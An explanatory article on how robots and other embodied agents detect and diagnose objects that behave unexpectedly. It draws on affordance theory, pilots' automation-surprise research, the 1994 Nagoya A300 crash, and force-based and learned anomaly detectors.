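# How robots and other embodied agents should respond when objects do not behave as they learned to expect

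## What is an affordance expectation, and how can the world violate it?

An embodied agent, such as a household robot, senses and acts through a body, either in the physical world or in a simulation of it. To do any work, it has to know what it can do with the things around it, for example that drawers slide, handles turn and floors hold weight. It learns most of this from other drawers, handles and floors, so some of what it has learned will be wrong in any particular kitchen.

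Suppose a household robot grips the handle of a kitchen drawer and pulls, and the drawer does not move. The robot can pull harder, try another way (perhaps by lifting the drawer front slightly or feeling for a catch), stop, or ask a person. Each response is right for some drawers and wrong for others, and those drawers feel much the same in the first half second of pulling. A firmer pull may be enough if the wood has swollen in damp weather, but a child lock is designed to withstand it. If a ladle has tipped up behind the frame, continuing to pull will bend the ladle or split the drawer front. The robot may also be pulling on a fixed panel, since many kitchen sinks have one underneath that looks just like a drawer.

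### Affordances, real and perceived

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance". *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, uses it for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance depends on the body as much as on the object. Water holds up a water bug but not a horse. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, because the hand cannot span it. By the same reasoning, a drawer affords opening to a robot whose gripper fits the handle and whose arm can move the load, but it may not afford opening to a smaller robot.

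For Gibson, an affordance exists whether or not anybody notices it, so people can misperceive it. An adult may mistake a closed glass door for an open doorway and walk into it. People can also miss an affordance that exists. When experimenters extended a sturdy sheet of plate glass over a drop, many babies of crawling age patted the glass but would not crawl out onto it. The glass would have held them, and patting it gave them evidence of that, but they relied more on what they saw.

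Donald Norman (1999) separated real affordances from perceived ones, which are the actions a user believes are possible. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, he pointed out that the two need not match. Anyone can touch a computer screen within reach, but only some screens detect the touch. A person who taps a monitor that can't detect touch and waits for a response has perceived an affordance that the monitor lacks.

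William Gaver's *Technology Affordances* (1991) names two mismatches between what an object appears to afford and what it does afford. A hidden affordance exists without any perceptible sign, as when a pit covered with brush affords falling. A false affordance is one that the object appears to have but doesn't. For example, a vertical door handle suggests pulling, but the door may be locked. In a kitchen, a drawer with no handle that springs open when pushed has a hidden affordance, and a dummy panel under the sink that looks as if it opens has a false one.

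Gaver also noticed that acting produces information that looking cannot. Nobody can see that a pivoting door handle turns, but a person can feel it turn by pressing lightly, and pulling then shows whether the door opens. A robot therefore also gets information from a failed pull on a drawer, and how much it learns depends on what it expected to feel.

An affordance expectation is what an agent has learned to expect about which actions an object allows, how the object will move in response, and how much force each action will take. It resembles Norman's perceived affordance but includes quantities. For example, a robot may expect a drawer to slide straight out about 40 centimetres under a light, steady pull. An object violates the expectation if it does not allow the action, as when the drawer stays shut, or if it responds differently than the agent expected, as when the drawer flies out.

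### How experience builds an expectation

Gibson believed that animals perceive basic affordances directly, without much learning. Liao, Todi and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering Affordance*, objected that this does not explain what happens when someone fails to climb a staircase that looked climbable, which ought to change how they perceive it. They proposed that people learn affordances by reinforcement, or trial and error. People become more likely to repeat an action with similar objects if it works, and less likely if it fails. On this account, perceiving a knob's affordances means predicting how well each possible movement would work.

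In Liao and colleagues' first experiment, 24 people handled small 3D-printed widgets in a short session. One set had a round widget that turned and a rectangular one that pressed, and the other set swapped the two. After each set, participants looked at a new round widget without touching it and rated how far it would allow each of five actions. Their ratings for pressing shifted with the set they had just used. One participant reported wanting to press the new widget only after another round one had turned out to be pressable. Ratings for pulling and sliding fell from the first round to the second, by which time participants had used four widgets that could be neither pulled nor slid. Ratings for rotating stayed about the same, and the researchers suggest that this is because people encounter so many round things that turn in everyday life.

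Their second experiment violated expectations by showing the same people a widget that looked like a slider but worked as a button. They could try one action per round. Twenty-two of the 24 expected it to slide, and everyone's first action failed. In the second round, eleven people favoured rotating, seven pressing and four tilting. By the fourth round, 23 had discovered that it was a button, and the other had decided that it did nothing. After the first failure, participants reported relying less on recognising the object and more on imagining movements. But this kind of switching is easy with plastic widgets on a desk, because the failure was obvious at once and a wrong try did no harm, which is not true of most things in a kitchen.

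Liao and colleagues then built the theory into a simulated robot arm, and the design shows in miniature how many robots learn. The arm follows a policy, the learned rule that turns what an agent senses into its next action. In symbols, π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The state here included the arm's joint angles, the size and position of the widget and the speed of its handle. An action was a set of seven motor forces. Training adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected value of

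Σ γ^(t−1) r_t

where r_t is the reward at time step t, and the discount γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The arm earned a reward of 1 for working the widget. At each step it lost up to 0.01 for being far from the handle, and up to another 0.01 for moving its joints fast.

No term in that sum penalizes force. The researchers compared the penalty on joint speed to the effort of moving, but an arm straining against a stuck handle hardly moves, so it incurs almost no penalty.

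After training, the arm succeeded in 91.3% of trials with buttons and 94.5% of trials with sliders. It first tried to slide the fake slider, as people had, and then needed nearly 40 more policy updates to reach a 90% success rate, whereas people had needed two to four tries. Liao and colleagues attribute the gap largely to people's much wider experience with everyday objects and their ability to learn from a few examples.

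### Where a robot keeps its expectations

The arm's expectation that slider-shaped things slide was implicit in its policy's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and nobody could have pointed to where it was stored. To find out which affordance the policy "perceived", the researchers had to label 1,000 successful movements with each widget, train a separate classifier to tell presses from slides, and run the arm's movements through it. The classifier was right 88% of the time.

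Other systems hold expectations explicitly. A planner is the part of a system that chooses the sequence of steps, and today it is often a language model that also reads images. Planners traditionally attach preconditions to each step, which must hold before the step can work, and predicted effects, which should hold afterwards. Baber (2018), in *Designing Smart Objects to Support Affording Situations*, gives an example that Abbate and Bass worked out for an aircraft cabin door. The door's lever affords lifting only if it sits at the bottom of its slot and the person is strong enough. In simplified form, the strength condition amounts to

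A × (P_cabin − P_outside) + L ≤ F

where A is the area of the door, the two P terms are the air pressures on either side of it, L is the load of the lever itself and F is the upward force that the person can apply. On the ground the pressures are nearly equal and an adult can lift the lever. At altitude the left side becomes enormous.

A kitchen planner might likewise encode the expectation that the drawer opens if the gripper has the handle, the catch is off and the friction is less than the arm's pull. If the pull fails, the robot has a short list of possible causes to check. But the list contains only what somebody thought to include, which probably leaves out the ladle behind the frame. Implicit expectations can cover far more situations, but they don't give the robot a list to check.

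An explicit expectation can also be a predicted force profile, a curve of how much force the pull should take at each point of the drawer's travel, much like the force models engineers have made for doors. For a drawer with a catch, the curve might show a small peak and then a low, level stretch. To compare the real pull with the curve, the robot needs force sensing, for instance from a sensor in the wrist or the load on its motors. The arm's compliance, or how far it gives way when something pushes back, also matters. A stiff arm commanded to move its hand back 20 centimetres will build up force against a stuck drawer even though it was never commanded to pull harder. A compliant arm gives way, which leaves the robot time to detect that something is wrong.

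The newest general-purpose robots rely on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. A VLA can work alongside a planner. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in 2026, one Google DeepMind model tracked the workflow while a VLA moved a humanoid's arms and hands. Together they sorted car parts with 96% success over an undisclosed number of trials, as the Chinese technology desk 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Homes are harder. A humanoid from the company Figure completed entire chores, such as making a bed or folding towels, in 56% of trials in 30 homes it had never entered, according to Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. Both machines are well ahead of ordinary robots, which still repeat a narrow sequence under a fixed program or a human operator's remote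 control, as Parada (2026) noted in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*.

Figure had trained its robot on these chores elsewhere and did not adjust the model to any of the 30 homes, 腾讯科技 reported. The simulated arm, by contrast, could keep training with the fake slider until it succeeded. A robot with fixed weights can respond to the stuck drawer only in ways its training has already given it, though some of those responses are useful. In one of Figure's demonstration videos, the robot missed its grasp on the last item on the floor and tried again from another angle without stopping to ask for help, 智东西 noted in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

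### Sorting violations by what the agent meets

A robot encounters a violation before it has identified the cause, so it helps to sort violations by what its vision and touch sensors detect at that moment.

The object may be absent. The robot reaches for the mug beside the sink, but someone has put it in the dishwasher, and the gripper closes on air. A policy may go through the rest of the motions anyway. Or an object may resist too much, like the drawer or an overtightened jar lid.

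An object may also resist too little. A robot that lifts an empty milk carton with the force needed for a full one will jerk it into the air, and a drawer with a broken stop falls to the floor when pulled. Gibson gives the example of an animal that mistakes quicksand for sand. Too little resistance leaves less time to react than too much, because the robot has already applied the force by the time it detects the mismatch.

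Sometimes the object moves, but in a different direction than the robot expected. A cupboard door may slide sideways instead of swinging, and some of those panels under kitchen sinks tip forward on a hinge to reveal a tray. The fake slider shows how one kind of violation can look like another. It seemed stuck to anyone who pushed it sideways, and only pressing it revealed that it could move.

An object may be temporarily unavailable. A washing machine door stays locked until the cycle is over, and a bathroom door stays locked while someone is inside. Neither door is faulty, and a robot that waits will be able to open it. In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) propose more objects like this, with physical controls that resist or retract while they are unsafe to use. Their examples include a button that connects a generator to the power grid and becomes easier to press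 as the two synchronize, and a button for a convertible's roof that retracts once the car is in gear. Some of these controls would block the action completely, while others would yield to extra force so that a person could override them. The idea has only early prototypes behind it, but it would make a robot's job harder, because the same stiffness could mean either that the action is forbidden for now or that it is allowed if the user presses harder.

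Finally, the object may move without the robot moving it, because it is automated or because someone else is acting on it. A soft-close drawer can close while the robot is reaching inside. Goedicke and colleagues describe a light switch that a home-automation system flips but people can still flip back. A robot on its way to turn on the light could find the switch already moving. A door that pushes back may have a child behind it. A robot can learn from one pull that an object is missing or stiffer than it should be, but not that the door will open in ten minutes or that a person is causing the force on the other side.

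## What do people do when a machine surprises them?

For decades, airline pilots have worked with autopilots that can move the controls and change an aircraft's speed, height or angle without a new command from the crew. Pilots sometimes have to work out whether a force on the controls comes from the air, a fault or the autopilot. A robot has a similar problem when it pulls on a door and the door pulls back. Researchers have surveyed pilots about ordinary flights, tested them in simulators and reconstructed their accidents second by second.

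An automation surprise occurs when a person notices that an automated system is not doing what they expected. Pilots tend to react by asking something like "What is it doing now?" De Boer and Dekker point out in *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) that the system may have been behaving unexpectedly for some time before anyone notices, and may already have done harm. They add that surprises are typical of systems that act without an immediate command, give weak feedback about their actions, and work in ways their users only partly understand.

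An expectation mismatch is a gap between what someone expects and what is actually the case, and a surprise reveals it. Someone who mistakes a dummy panel for a drawer has a mismatch from the first glance, but is surprised only when they pull. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) use the term specifically for cases where people expect more of an automated system than it can do.

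### How often surprises happen, and why

Most surprises end harmlessly. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three a year. Under 10% of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, roughly a speed, height or setting the plane should not have had. Only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex autopilot modes and on duty periods of over eight hours. If robots' surprises are similar, it would be a mistake to treat every one as an emergency.

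De Boer and Dekker used the same questionnaires to compare two explanations for these surprises. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey had traced them to faulty cognition in the individual. They argued that when a machine works well for a long time, its operator becomes complacent, trusts it too much and stops checking it. The other explanation is based on sensemaking, the continual effort to fit what one observes to what one expects. On this view, pilots are usually paying attention, but nobody fully understands a modern cockpit, so a pilot's understanding of it sometimes stops matching what the pilot observes.

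Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% reported no change in their trust and only 9% reported a large loss. Of the 176 who said how the surprise came to light, 89% had noticed it themselves. These results suggest that complacency was not the main cause. If it were, de Boer and Dekker reasoned, a surprise would sharply reduce trust, and an alarm or a colleague would usually expose the problem.

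The answers about causes are harder to interpret. Pilots could name several causes for each surprise, and they named a system malfunction for 63% of the surprises. De Boer and Dekker treat most of these reported malfunctions as misunderstandings, because certified aircraft systems seldom break, but they accept that only a closer study of individual cases could confirm this. They also report that excessive trust made up just 12% of the 315 reasons pilots gave, but pilots named it for 21% of the 180 surprises. Complacent people may not recognise their own complacency, and no such survey can count mismatches that nobody noticed. The results favour sensemaking, but less strongly than De Boer and Dekker suggest.

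### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Psychologists who study sensemaking call a person's current understanding of a situation a frame, which guides what the person notices and does. Landman, Groen and colleagues, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), describe frames as sets of related knowledge and procedures. When the facts stop fitting the frame, the person has to reframe, or switch to a different understanding, and this takes effort that stress can disrupt. Someone who struggles to reframe may be confused, lose track of what is happening or settle on a new frame that is also wrong.

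A frame also determines how people interpret evidence. Resistance is a reason to pull harder if they think a drawer is stiff, but a reason to let go if they suspect it is a fixed panel.

Landman and colleagues tested what happens when pilots have the wrong frame for a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot must push the nose down before levelling the wings and adjusting the power. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, practised recovering from eight upsets, including four stalls, in a moving simulator.

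Each pilot then went through one more stall scenario twice. A strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator pushed the nose up by adjusting the trim, a setting that holds the nose at a steady angle. In one run, the pilots knew that the stall would come as they crossed a landmark. In the other, the researchers had led them to believe that they were starting a new part of the experiment, about illusions of motion, and asked them to climb at the landmark and pay attention to how the pitching felt. Just before the landmark, the researchers also asked for a rating on a sickness scale mounted beside the throttles, which drew the pilots' eyes away from the instruments before the stall began.

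Sixteen of the 20 pilots began with the correct nose-down control when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them. Their mean response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. They also followed the rest of the procedure less well when surprised, and no pilot followed it better. One said afterwards that he had had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

A pilot could push the nose down and still fail to begin the recovery correctly, because the researchers also required no strong roll or rudder input within two seconds of the push. One pilot had met every criterion when he expected the stall. When surprised, he pushed fully forward about six seconds after the tailwind began, but one wing had started to drop, and he applied full roll control at the same time instead of pushing first.

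The sickness scale partly explains the longer response times, since a pilot who is looking away from the instruments will respond slowly whatever frame he has. The wrong first movements are better evidence of trouble with reframing. Even so, every pilot recovered without approaching a critical safety limit, and the surprise increased their altitude loss by less than 200 feet on average.

### Surprise without startle

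Surprise and startle often occur together, but they are different reactions. Surprise is a mismatch between events and expectations, while startle is the body's response to something sudden, intense or threatening. A person blinks and flinches within about a tenth of a second, and if the threat continues, the heart speeds up and the body releases stress hormones. A loud bang can startle someone who expected it, and a display that quietly goes blank can surprise a pilot without startling them.

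Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. They had 26 pilots fly eight short scenarios in a simulated light aircraft. In one an engine failed, in another heavy cargo slid towards the tail with a loud scrape, and in others lightning struck or the main flight display went black. Two were ordinary flights. While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. After each flight they rated how startled and how surprised they had been, on scales from 1 to 5.

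The researchers then modelled how far each pilot's reaction time on the number task had slowed from its baseline. In simplified form,

slowing = b₀ + b₁ × startle + b₂ × surprise + scenario effect + pilot effect

The estimate for b₁ was 0.049 seconds, so each extra point of startle went with a delay of 49 milliseconds. The estimate for b₂ did not differ significantly from zero, so surprise had no statistically significant effect on how fast the pilots processed the numbers.

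This result can be consistent with the stall experiment because the two studies measured different things. Landman and colleagues measured what pilots did with the aircraft, while Chen and colleagues told pilots to put flying first and measured how fast they sorted numbers as a side task. A pilot with the wrong frame could sort numbers at full speed and still make the wrong movement.

The studies also produced surprise in different ways. Landman and colleagues kept the event the same and changed what the pilots expected, deliberately giving them a frame that would not fit. Chen and colleagues changed the event, and some of their surprises needed little reframing. For instance, when the main display went black, the pilot could look out of the window or use the backup. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may not have been complex enough to demand much extra thought.

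The model may also miss part of the effect. Because each scenario has its own term, b₂ reflects only whether pilots who were more surprised than others by the same event also reacted more slowly. It leaves out any slowing that an event caused in everyone. Across the eight scenarios, the more surprising ones had slower reactions (correlation 0.72). But those scenarios were also more startling, and the three in which pilots had to correct the aircraft by hand were among the slowest, so eight averages cannot show whether surprise, startle or manual correction was responsible.

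The pilots in the stall experiment were also startled. When the stall was unexpected, their average startle rating rose from 1.2 to 4.3 out of 10, while their surprise rating rose from 1.4 to 8.4. Startle may therefore explain some of their errors. Together, the two studies suggest that startle briefly slows people down, while surprise does most harm when the right action depends on seeing the situation differently.

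### Force chosen before contact

People also commit to an amount of force before they can feel whether it is right. Kimpara, Mbanisi and colleagues (2020), in *Force Anticipation and Its Potential Implications*, asked nine people to push a plate exactly 10 centimetres in under a second. A cable connected the plate to a weight of 0.2, 1 or 5 kilograms behind a curtain. After at least 48 trials with correct labels, each person did 15 in which a board reading "Light", "Medium" or "Heavy" was sometimes wrong.

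When the board named a heavier load than the real one, people sent the plate more than 20% too far in over 80% of trials, compared with about 20% of trials when the label was correct. They knew some labels would be false, but the researchers had asked them to trust the board.

The timing explains why participants could not simply correct themselves. Force began to build about 156 milliseconds after the shoulder muscle became active, peaked at about 195 and dipped at about 265. Kimpara and colleagues interpret this first pulse as planned in advance, and think corrections based on touch came later. With the 5-kilogram weight, the plate often did not move until a second pulse, as if the person had felt the load and pushed again. With a light weight, the first pulse moved the plate before any correction could arrive.

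The apparatus exaggerated this difference. The hand could push the plate but not pull it back, so overshoots were permanent, and the design made undershooting impossible. Overshoots are easier to correct with a real drawer because a person keeps hold of the handle. People also plan for the end of the movement. In an earlier experiment that Kimpara and colleagues cite, people pulling open a drawer tightened their grip before it reached its stop. Still, a drawer with a broken stop can surprise a person as well as a robot.

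### Pushing against an autopilot at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the 100-second sequence of events.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever, which puts the aircraft into go-around mode to abandon the landing and climb away. Thrust increased and the plane levelled off above its proper path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode and get back down to the path, so the first officer pushed the control wheel forward. Thirteen seconds after he had triggered the lever, both autopilots came on. Investigators could not establish who had engaged them or why. Because the aircraft was still in go-around mode,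 the autopilots began commanding the nose up.

An airliner's tail can tilt the nose in two ways. The control wheel moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, and the tailplane itself can also tilt slowly to trim the aircraft. The first officer's push overrode the autopilots at the elevators but did not stop them from moving the tailplane. Over about 18 seconds, the autopilots moved the tailplane from −5.3 to −12.3 degrees, close to its nose-up limit. The tailplane has about three times the area of the elevators, so each degree of its movement has a much larger effect.

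For a while the two effects cancelled out and the aircraft flew level. Then, as the first officer reduced thrust, it began to descend. The captain probably believed that the pushing was working, and he repeatedly told the first officer to push. This was force escalation, which means applying more force in the same direction after an action has failed. The failure was especially hard to recognise because the plane did go down at first.

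After 44 seconds the first officer switched the autopilots off. They stopped opposing him, but the tailplane stayed where it was, and two seconds later he reported, "I still cannot push it down". As the aircraft slowed and its nose rose, automatic stall protection added thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over and pushed the wheel to its limit but could not bring the nose down. He then gave up the landing and applied full thrust. The aircraft climbed steeply, its nose at one point more than 40 degrees up, until it stalled and fell.

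The commission considered several false beliefs that could have led the captain to keep ordering more pressure. He may not have known that the autopilots were on. He may have thought that the first officer had already cancelled go-around mode. Or he may have believed that a pilot could overpower the autopilot, as his experience on Boeing 747s might have suggested. The A300 encouraged that last belief, since pilots could help the autopilot by pressing on the wheel in some phases of an approach. The operating manual contained a caution about doing so in go-around mode, but the investigators found its descriptions hard for pilots to understand. The aircraft also did not adequately alert the crew that the tailplane was moving.

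The best clue was the wheel, which had become abnormally hard to push. Only the first officer could feel this, and he was slow to report it. The investigators thought he was under heavy stress because he had triggered the lever by mistake and then received one instruction after another. The captain was therefore giving instructions without feeling the resistance himself. Even after he took the wheel, he apparently never realised how far the tailplane had moved.

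The findings on the crash do not clearly support either side of the argument over complacency and sensemaking. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission judged that the captain was not aware enough of the situation and took over late. But FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the commission also found deficiencies in the design of the flight-control computers and in the crew's training. One crash cannot show how crews usually respond, and the Dutch survey suggests that few surprises end anything like this. But the crash does show how a crew can keep a wrong frame despite much contrary evidence when each piece seems to call for more of the same action.

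The simulated stall in the experiment also involved a trim change that none of the pilots noticed, but the right response was to push the wheel forward at once. At Nagoya, pushing while the autopilots were on allowed the problem to build up. No general rule about pushing harder or easing off would have worked in both cases.

### Unready for failure

A person can see a problem and still expect the machine to handle it. In a review of 52 papers on people and automation, Vu and colleagues conclude that people who expect too much of a system may perform worse because they do not expect to have to handle its failures.

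In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable self-driving system in three test-track experiments. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. In the group of 76 for which the paper gives crash figures, 21 drivers hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes. These drivers saw the object but did not realize that they had to act.

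This complicates the idea that complacency is inattention. These drivers needed a different prediction of what the car would do next. More monitoring would not have helped them much, because they were already looking.

People can base such predictions on very little. *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) reports experiments in which subtle differences in how the researchers described an automated system changed how much people depended on it. The effect persisted through some of the system's failures and successes, then faded as people gained experience. A misleading description therefore matters most when people first use a system.

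### What carries over to a robot

None of these experiments tested how robots respond, so we can use them to decide which failures to look for in robots but not to estimate how common those failures are. Acting on a wrong understanding of the situation is clearly one to look for, because it doesn't depend on human biology. A planner that has classified the panel under the sink as a drawer may attribute each failed pull to friction and keep choosing actions that make sense only for drawers. Telling the robot to "open the drawer under the sink" makes this more likely, much as a description shaped what Mayer and colleagues' participants expected.

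A robot's planner can also be in a position like the captain's at Nagoya. If it works from camera images while a separate controller moves the arm, it may have no access to the force at the gripper. It could then order one pull after another without the strongest evidence against pulling. Passing the force readings to the planner would supply that evidence, though the planner would still have to interpret it correctly.

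Robots can also plan force in advance, but the delay before they correct it may differ from a person's. A robot with a fast force sensor could cut a pull short sooner than a person could. But any robot that commits to a stretch of movement before checking its sensors again acts on its expectation alone until the next check. A wrong expectation does more harm when that stretch is longer or the arm is stiffer.

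Robots have no evident counterpart to the bodily startle response, since they have no racing heart or stress hormones to interfere with their next decision. A robot with a microphone would register a loud crack from the drawer only as more data. Pilots may benefit from learning to manage stress, but that is no reason to build a recovery period into a robot. A pause helps a robot only if it uses the time to sense something new or reconsider what it is pulling on.

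## How can an agent tell what has gone wrong?

After a failed pull, a robot has to find out whether something is wrong with the drawer and, if so, what. Bonin, Strickland and Durand call these two jobs detection and diagnosis in *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026). Detection requires only a good idea of what a normal pull feels like, so a robot can detect a fault that nobody foresaw. Diagnosis also requires a set of possible causes and evidence that distinguishes them. A smoke alarm only detects, since it reacts the same way to a house fire and burnt toast.

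### Predict, compare, raise an alarm

A robot can detect a problem by repeating three steps throughout a movement. It predicts what its sensors should read at this point, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and raises an alarm if the difference passes a threshold. Suppose that μ(x) is the force the robot expects when the drawer is x centimetres open, and σ(x) is how much that force usually varies from one drawer to the next. The robot raises an alarm if the measured force f satisfies

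f ≥ μ(x) + n × σ(x)

where n sets how large a deviation the robot tolerates.

Choosing n involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed faults, as an invented example shows. Suppose normal drawers take 8 newtons on average to open (a newton is roughly the weight of a small apple), with a standard deviation of 2, and the forces follow a bell curve. With n = 2, the threshold is 12 newtons. If the robot checks once per pull, about 23 of every 1,000 normal pulls will set off a false alarm. If a spoon caught in the runner raises the average to 13 newtons, with the same spread, the robot will miss 31% of the caught spoons. Raising n to 3 cuts false alarms to about one in 1,000, but the robot then misses 69% of the spoons. No value of n makes both errors small, because the two sets of forces overlap. To reduce both, the robot would need a more precise prediction or another sensor.

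Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones, because most pulls are normal. If a spoon is caught in ten of every 1,000 pulls, the 12-newton threshold produces about seven correct alarms and 23 false ones.

If a drawer does not move at all and the robot keeps pulling, the force will eventually cross even a high threshold, as long as the arm can pull that hard. The robot will then detect the problem, but a higher threshold lets it pull harder on the drawer first, possibly hard enough to bend a ladle.

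### Learning from other people's doors

To set μ and σ, a robot needs to know how much force it takes to move ordinary objects. Jain and Kemp (2013), in *Improving robot manipulation with data-driven object-centric models of everyday forces*, pointed out that almost nobody had published such data, and that people who open doors rely on a lifetime of experience. They and their colleagues had already asked people to use a hook with a force sensor to open doors and drawers in six homes and an office in Atlanta, while a motion-capture system tracked the handle. The 2013 study used 148 slow openings of 26 doors.

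The researchers kept two quantities from each recording: the angle of the door and the part of the force that pointed along the handle's path, since the rest only strains the hinges. These quantities describe the door rather than the arm that opens it. Two people and two differently built robots produced very similar curves of force against angle on the same door, so a robot could use recordings of people.

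A spring-loaded door took about 60 newtons to start moving, while a kitchen cabinet took less than 5. Refrigerators resisted most at the start, when the magnetic seal let go. A single fixed force limit therefore doesn't suit every door. If the limit is 10 newtons, the robot will give up on spring-loaded doors that work properly, and if it is 60, the robot may break a locked cabinet.

Jain and Kemp instead calculated μ and σ at each degree of opening from other doors of the same class, such as refrigerators or kitchen cabinets. They assumed that the robot already knew the class, perhaps from its camera. After opening a door successfully, the robot could combine that door's forces with those of the class. Jain and Kemp compared this detector with two simpler rules, one using a fixed force limit and the other a multiple of the force at the start of the pull. They simulated locks and obstacles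 as a force that keeps rising while the door stays still, and left out all data from the door under test. At every false-alarm rate, the class-based detector raised the alarm at a lower excess force than either simple rule. Adding data from one earlier opening of the same door reduced the excess further.

They then recorded two real robots, Cody and the PR2, in six trials where a box or chair blocked the door or the cabinet was locked. They set n to the lowest value that gave no false alarms on any of the human recordings. When the detector treated each door as new, it needed an average of 4.0 newtons of excess force and 5.4 seconds to raise the alarm. When it could use data from one previous opening, it needed 3.0 newtons and 1.7 seconds. Most of the difference in time comes from one trial, in which the PR2 pulled on a locked cabinet for 25.5 seconds before the first-opening detector would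 have raised the alarm. With Cody pulling on another locked cabinet, detection took only 1.4 seconds. The excess forces in those two trials were almost the same, at 5.7 and 6.2 newtons, so the PR2 must have been building up force much more slowly, and detection time alone is a poor guide to how much strain a robot has put on a door.

The six trials are weaker evidence about unfamiliar doors than the simulated trials, because the human recordings included the same refrigerator and cabinets that the robots opened. The researchers also ran the detector on the data afterwards, so neither robot reacted to an alarm. The detector has only an upper limit, so a door that swings open with no resistance or a drawer with a broken stop would not set it off.

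Jain and Kemp built a robot, El-E, that could recognise when a door was locked. Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, describes the fixed sequence of steps El-E followed after a person pointed out the handle with a laser. El-E located the handle, decided whether the door was locked, twisted the handle, decided whether the door would push open, and drove through. Several of these steps could end in an explicit failure state. In 30 trials on six doors, El-E recognised the locked door in all six locked trials and completed the task in 21 of the 24 unlocked trials. When it failed, it stopped safely.

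Six trials are not many, since a robot that recognised locked doors only 60% of the time would still get six in a row right about one time in 20. The decision was also easier than a general diagnosis, because El-E only had to choose between "locked" and "not locked". It might well have classified a door jammed in its frame as locked.

### Learned detectors and their thresholds

A force curve for each class of door works when the task is always to open a door. For robots that do many tasks, researchers now train neural networks to recognise what a normal run looks like. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains one on 50 successful demonstrations of each of ten simulated tasks. The system tracks the outlines of the relevant objects in the camera image, along with the arm's joints and gripper. It then calculates p(x | s, τ), the probability density of the objects' movement x given the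 robot's state s and the task τ. The anomaly score is −log p, which is high when the movement is improbable. If the arm rises as though carrying a mug but the mug stays on the table, the score goes up. Because the training uses only successes, nobody has to list the possible failures in advance.

Zhou and colleagues tested the detector, RC-NF, on grippers that failed to close, objects that slipped, and arms that headed for the wrong compartment. They measured how often a detector would score a moment after the fault higher than a normal moment, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RC-NF averaged 0.93. GPT-5, the best of three general-purpose models from 2025 tested on the same runs, averaged 0.85 and did no better than chance when the arm headed for the wrong compartment. Newer models may have closed that gap, but RC-NF can respond within 100 milliseconds, while a general-purpose model that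 reasons through several steps may take seconds, during which the arm keeps moving.

The researchers used RC-NF to monitor a vision-language-action model (VLA) as it controlled a real arm placing a ball in an open drawer. In one test, they took the ball out of the gripper and put it back on the table. The instruction still made sense, so the arm only had to return to its starting posture and try again. In another test, the drawer closed midway through the task. Without RC-NF, the VLA kept going and failed. With RC-NF, the anomaly score rose sharply, the arm paused, and a higher-level controller (which could be a person or a language-model planner) made a new plan that began with opening the drawer.

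The anomaly score rose in both situations, so it did not distinguish them. The system first tries the easier remedy, bringing the arm back to a familiar state, and requests a new plan if it needs one. In effect, it diagnoses the problem by finding out which remedy works. This is reasonable with a ball on a table, but it would be riskier with a stuck drawer, where the wrong remedy could break something. RC-NF also has no force sensor input, so it could detect a stuck drawer only by observing that the drawer was not moving as expected.

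Unlike a force, an anomaly score has no natural unit, so it is not obvious where to set the threshold. Many recent detectors use conformal prediction. In the simplest version, engineers test the detector on successful runs that it did not train on and record the highest score in each. With 19 such runs, they can set the threshold at the highest of the 19 peaks. A twentieth successful run then has about a one in 20 chance of exceeding it, because any of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak. Engineers choose the acceptable false-alarm rate, α, which is 0.05 in this example. A lower α raises the threshold and so reduces false alarms, as *SAFECAST* (2026) notes. But a higher threshold also delays the alarms that do come, so *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) plots accuracy against detection time for every α from 0.01 to 1.

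This method limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a rule that covers both. The rule requires recordings of both failed and successful runs, and accepts a threshold only if false alarms and failures not caught in time both stay under set limits. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns none, so engineers know their detector is not good enough yet.

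Even the limit on false alarms holds only when new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that its guarantee applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions. A household robot in a new kitchen is outside those conditions, so it may raise an alarm just because the drawer fronts are an unusual colour.

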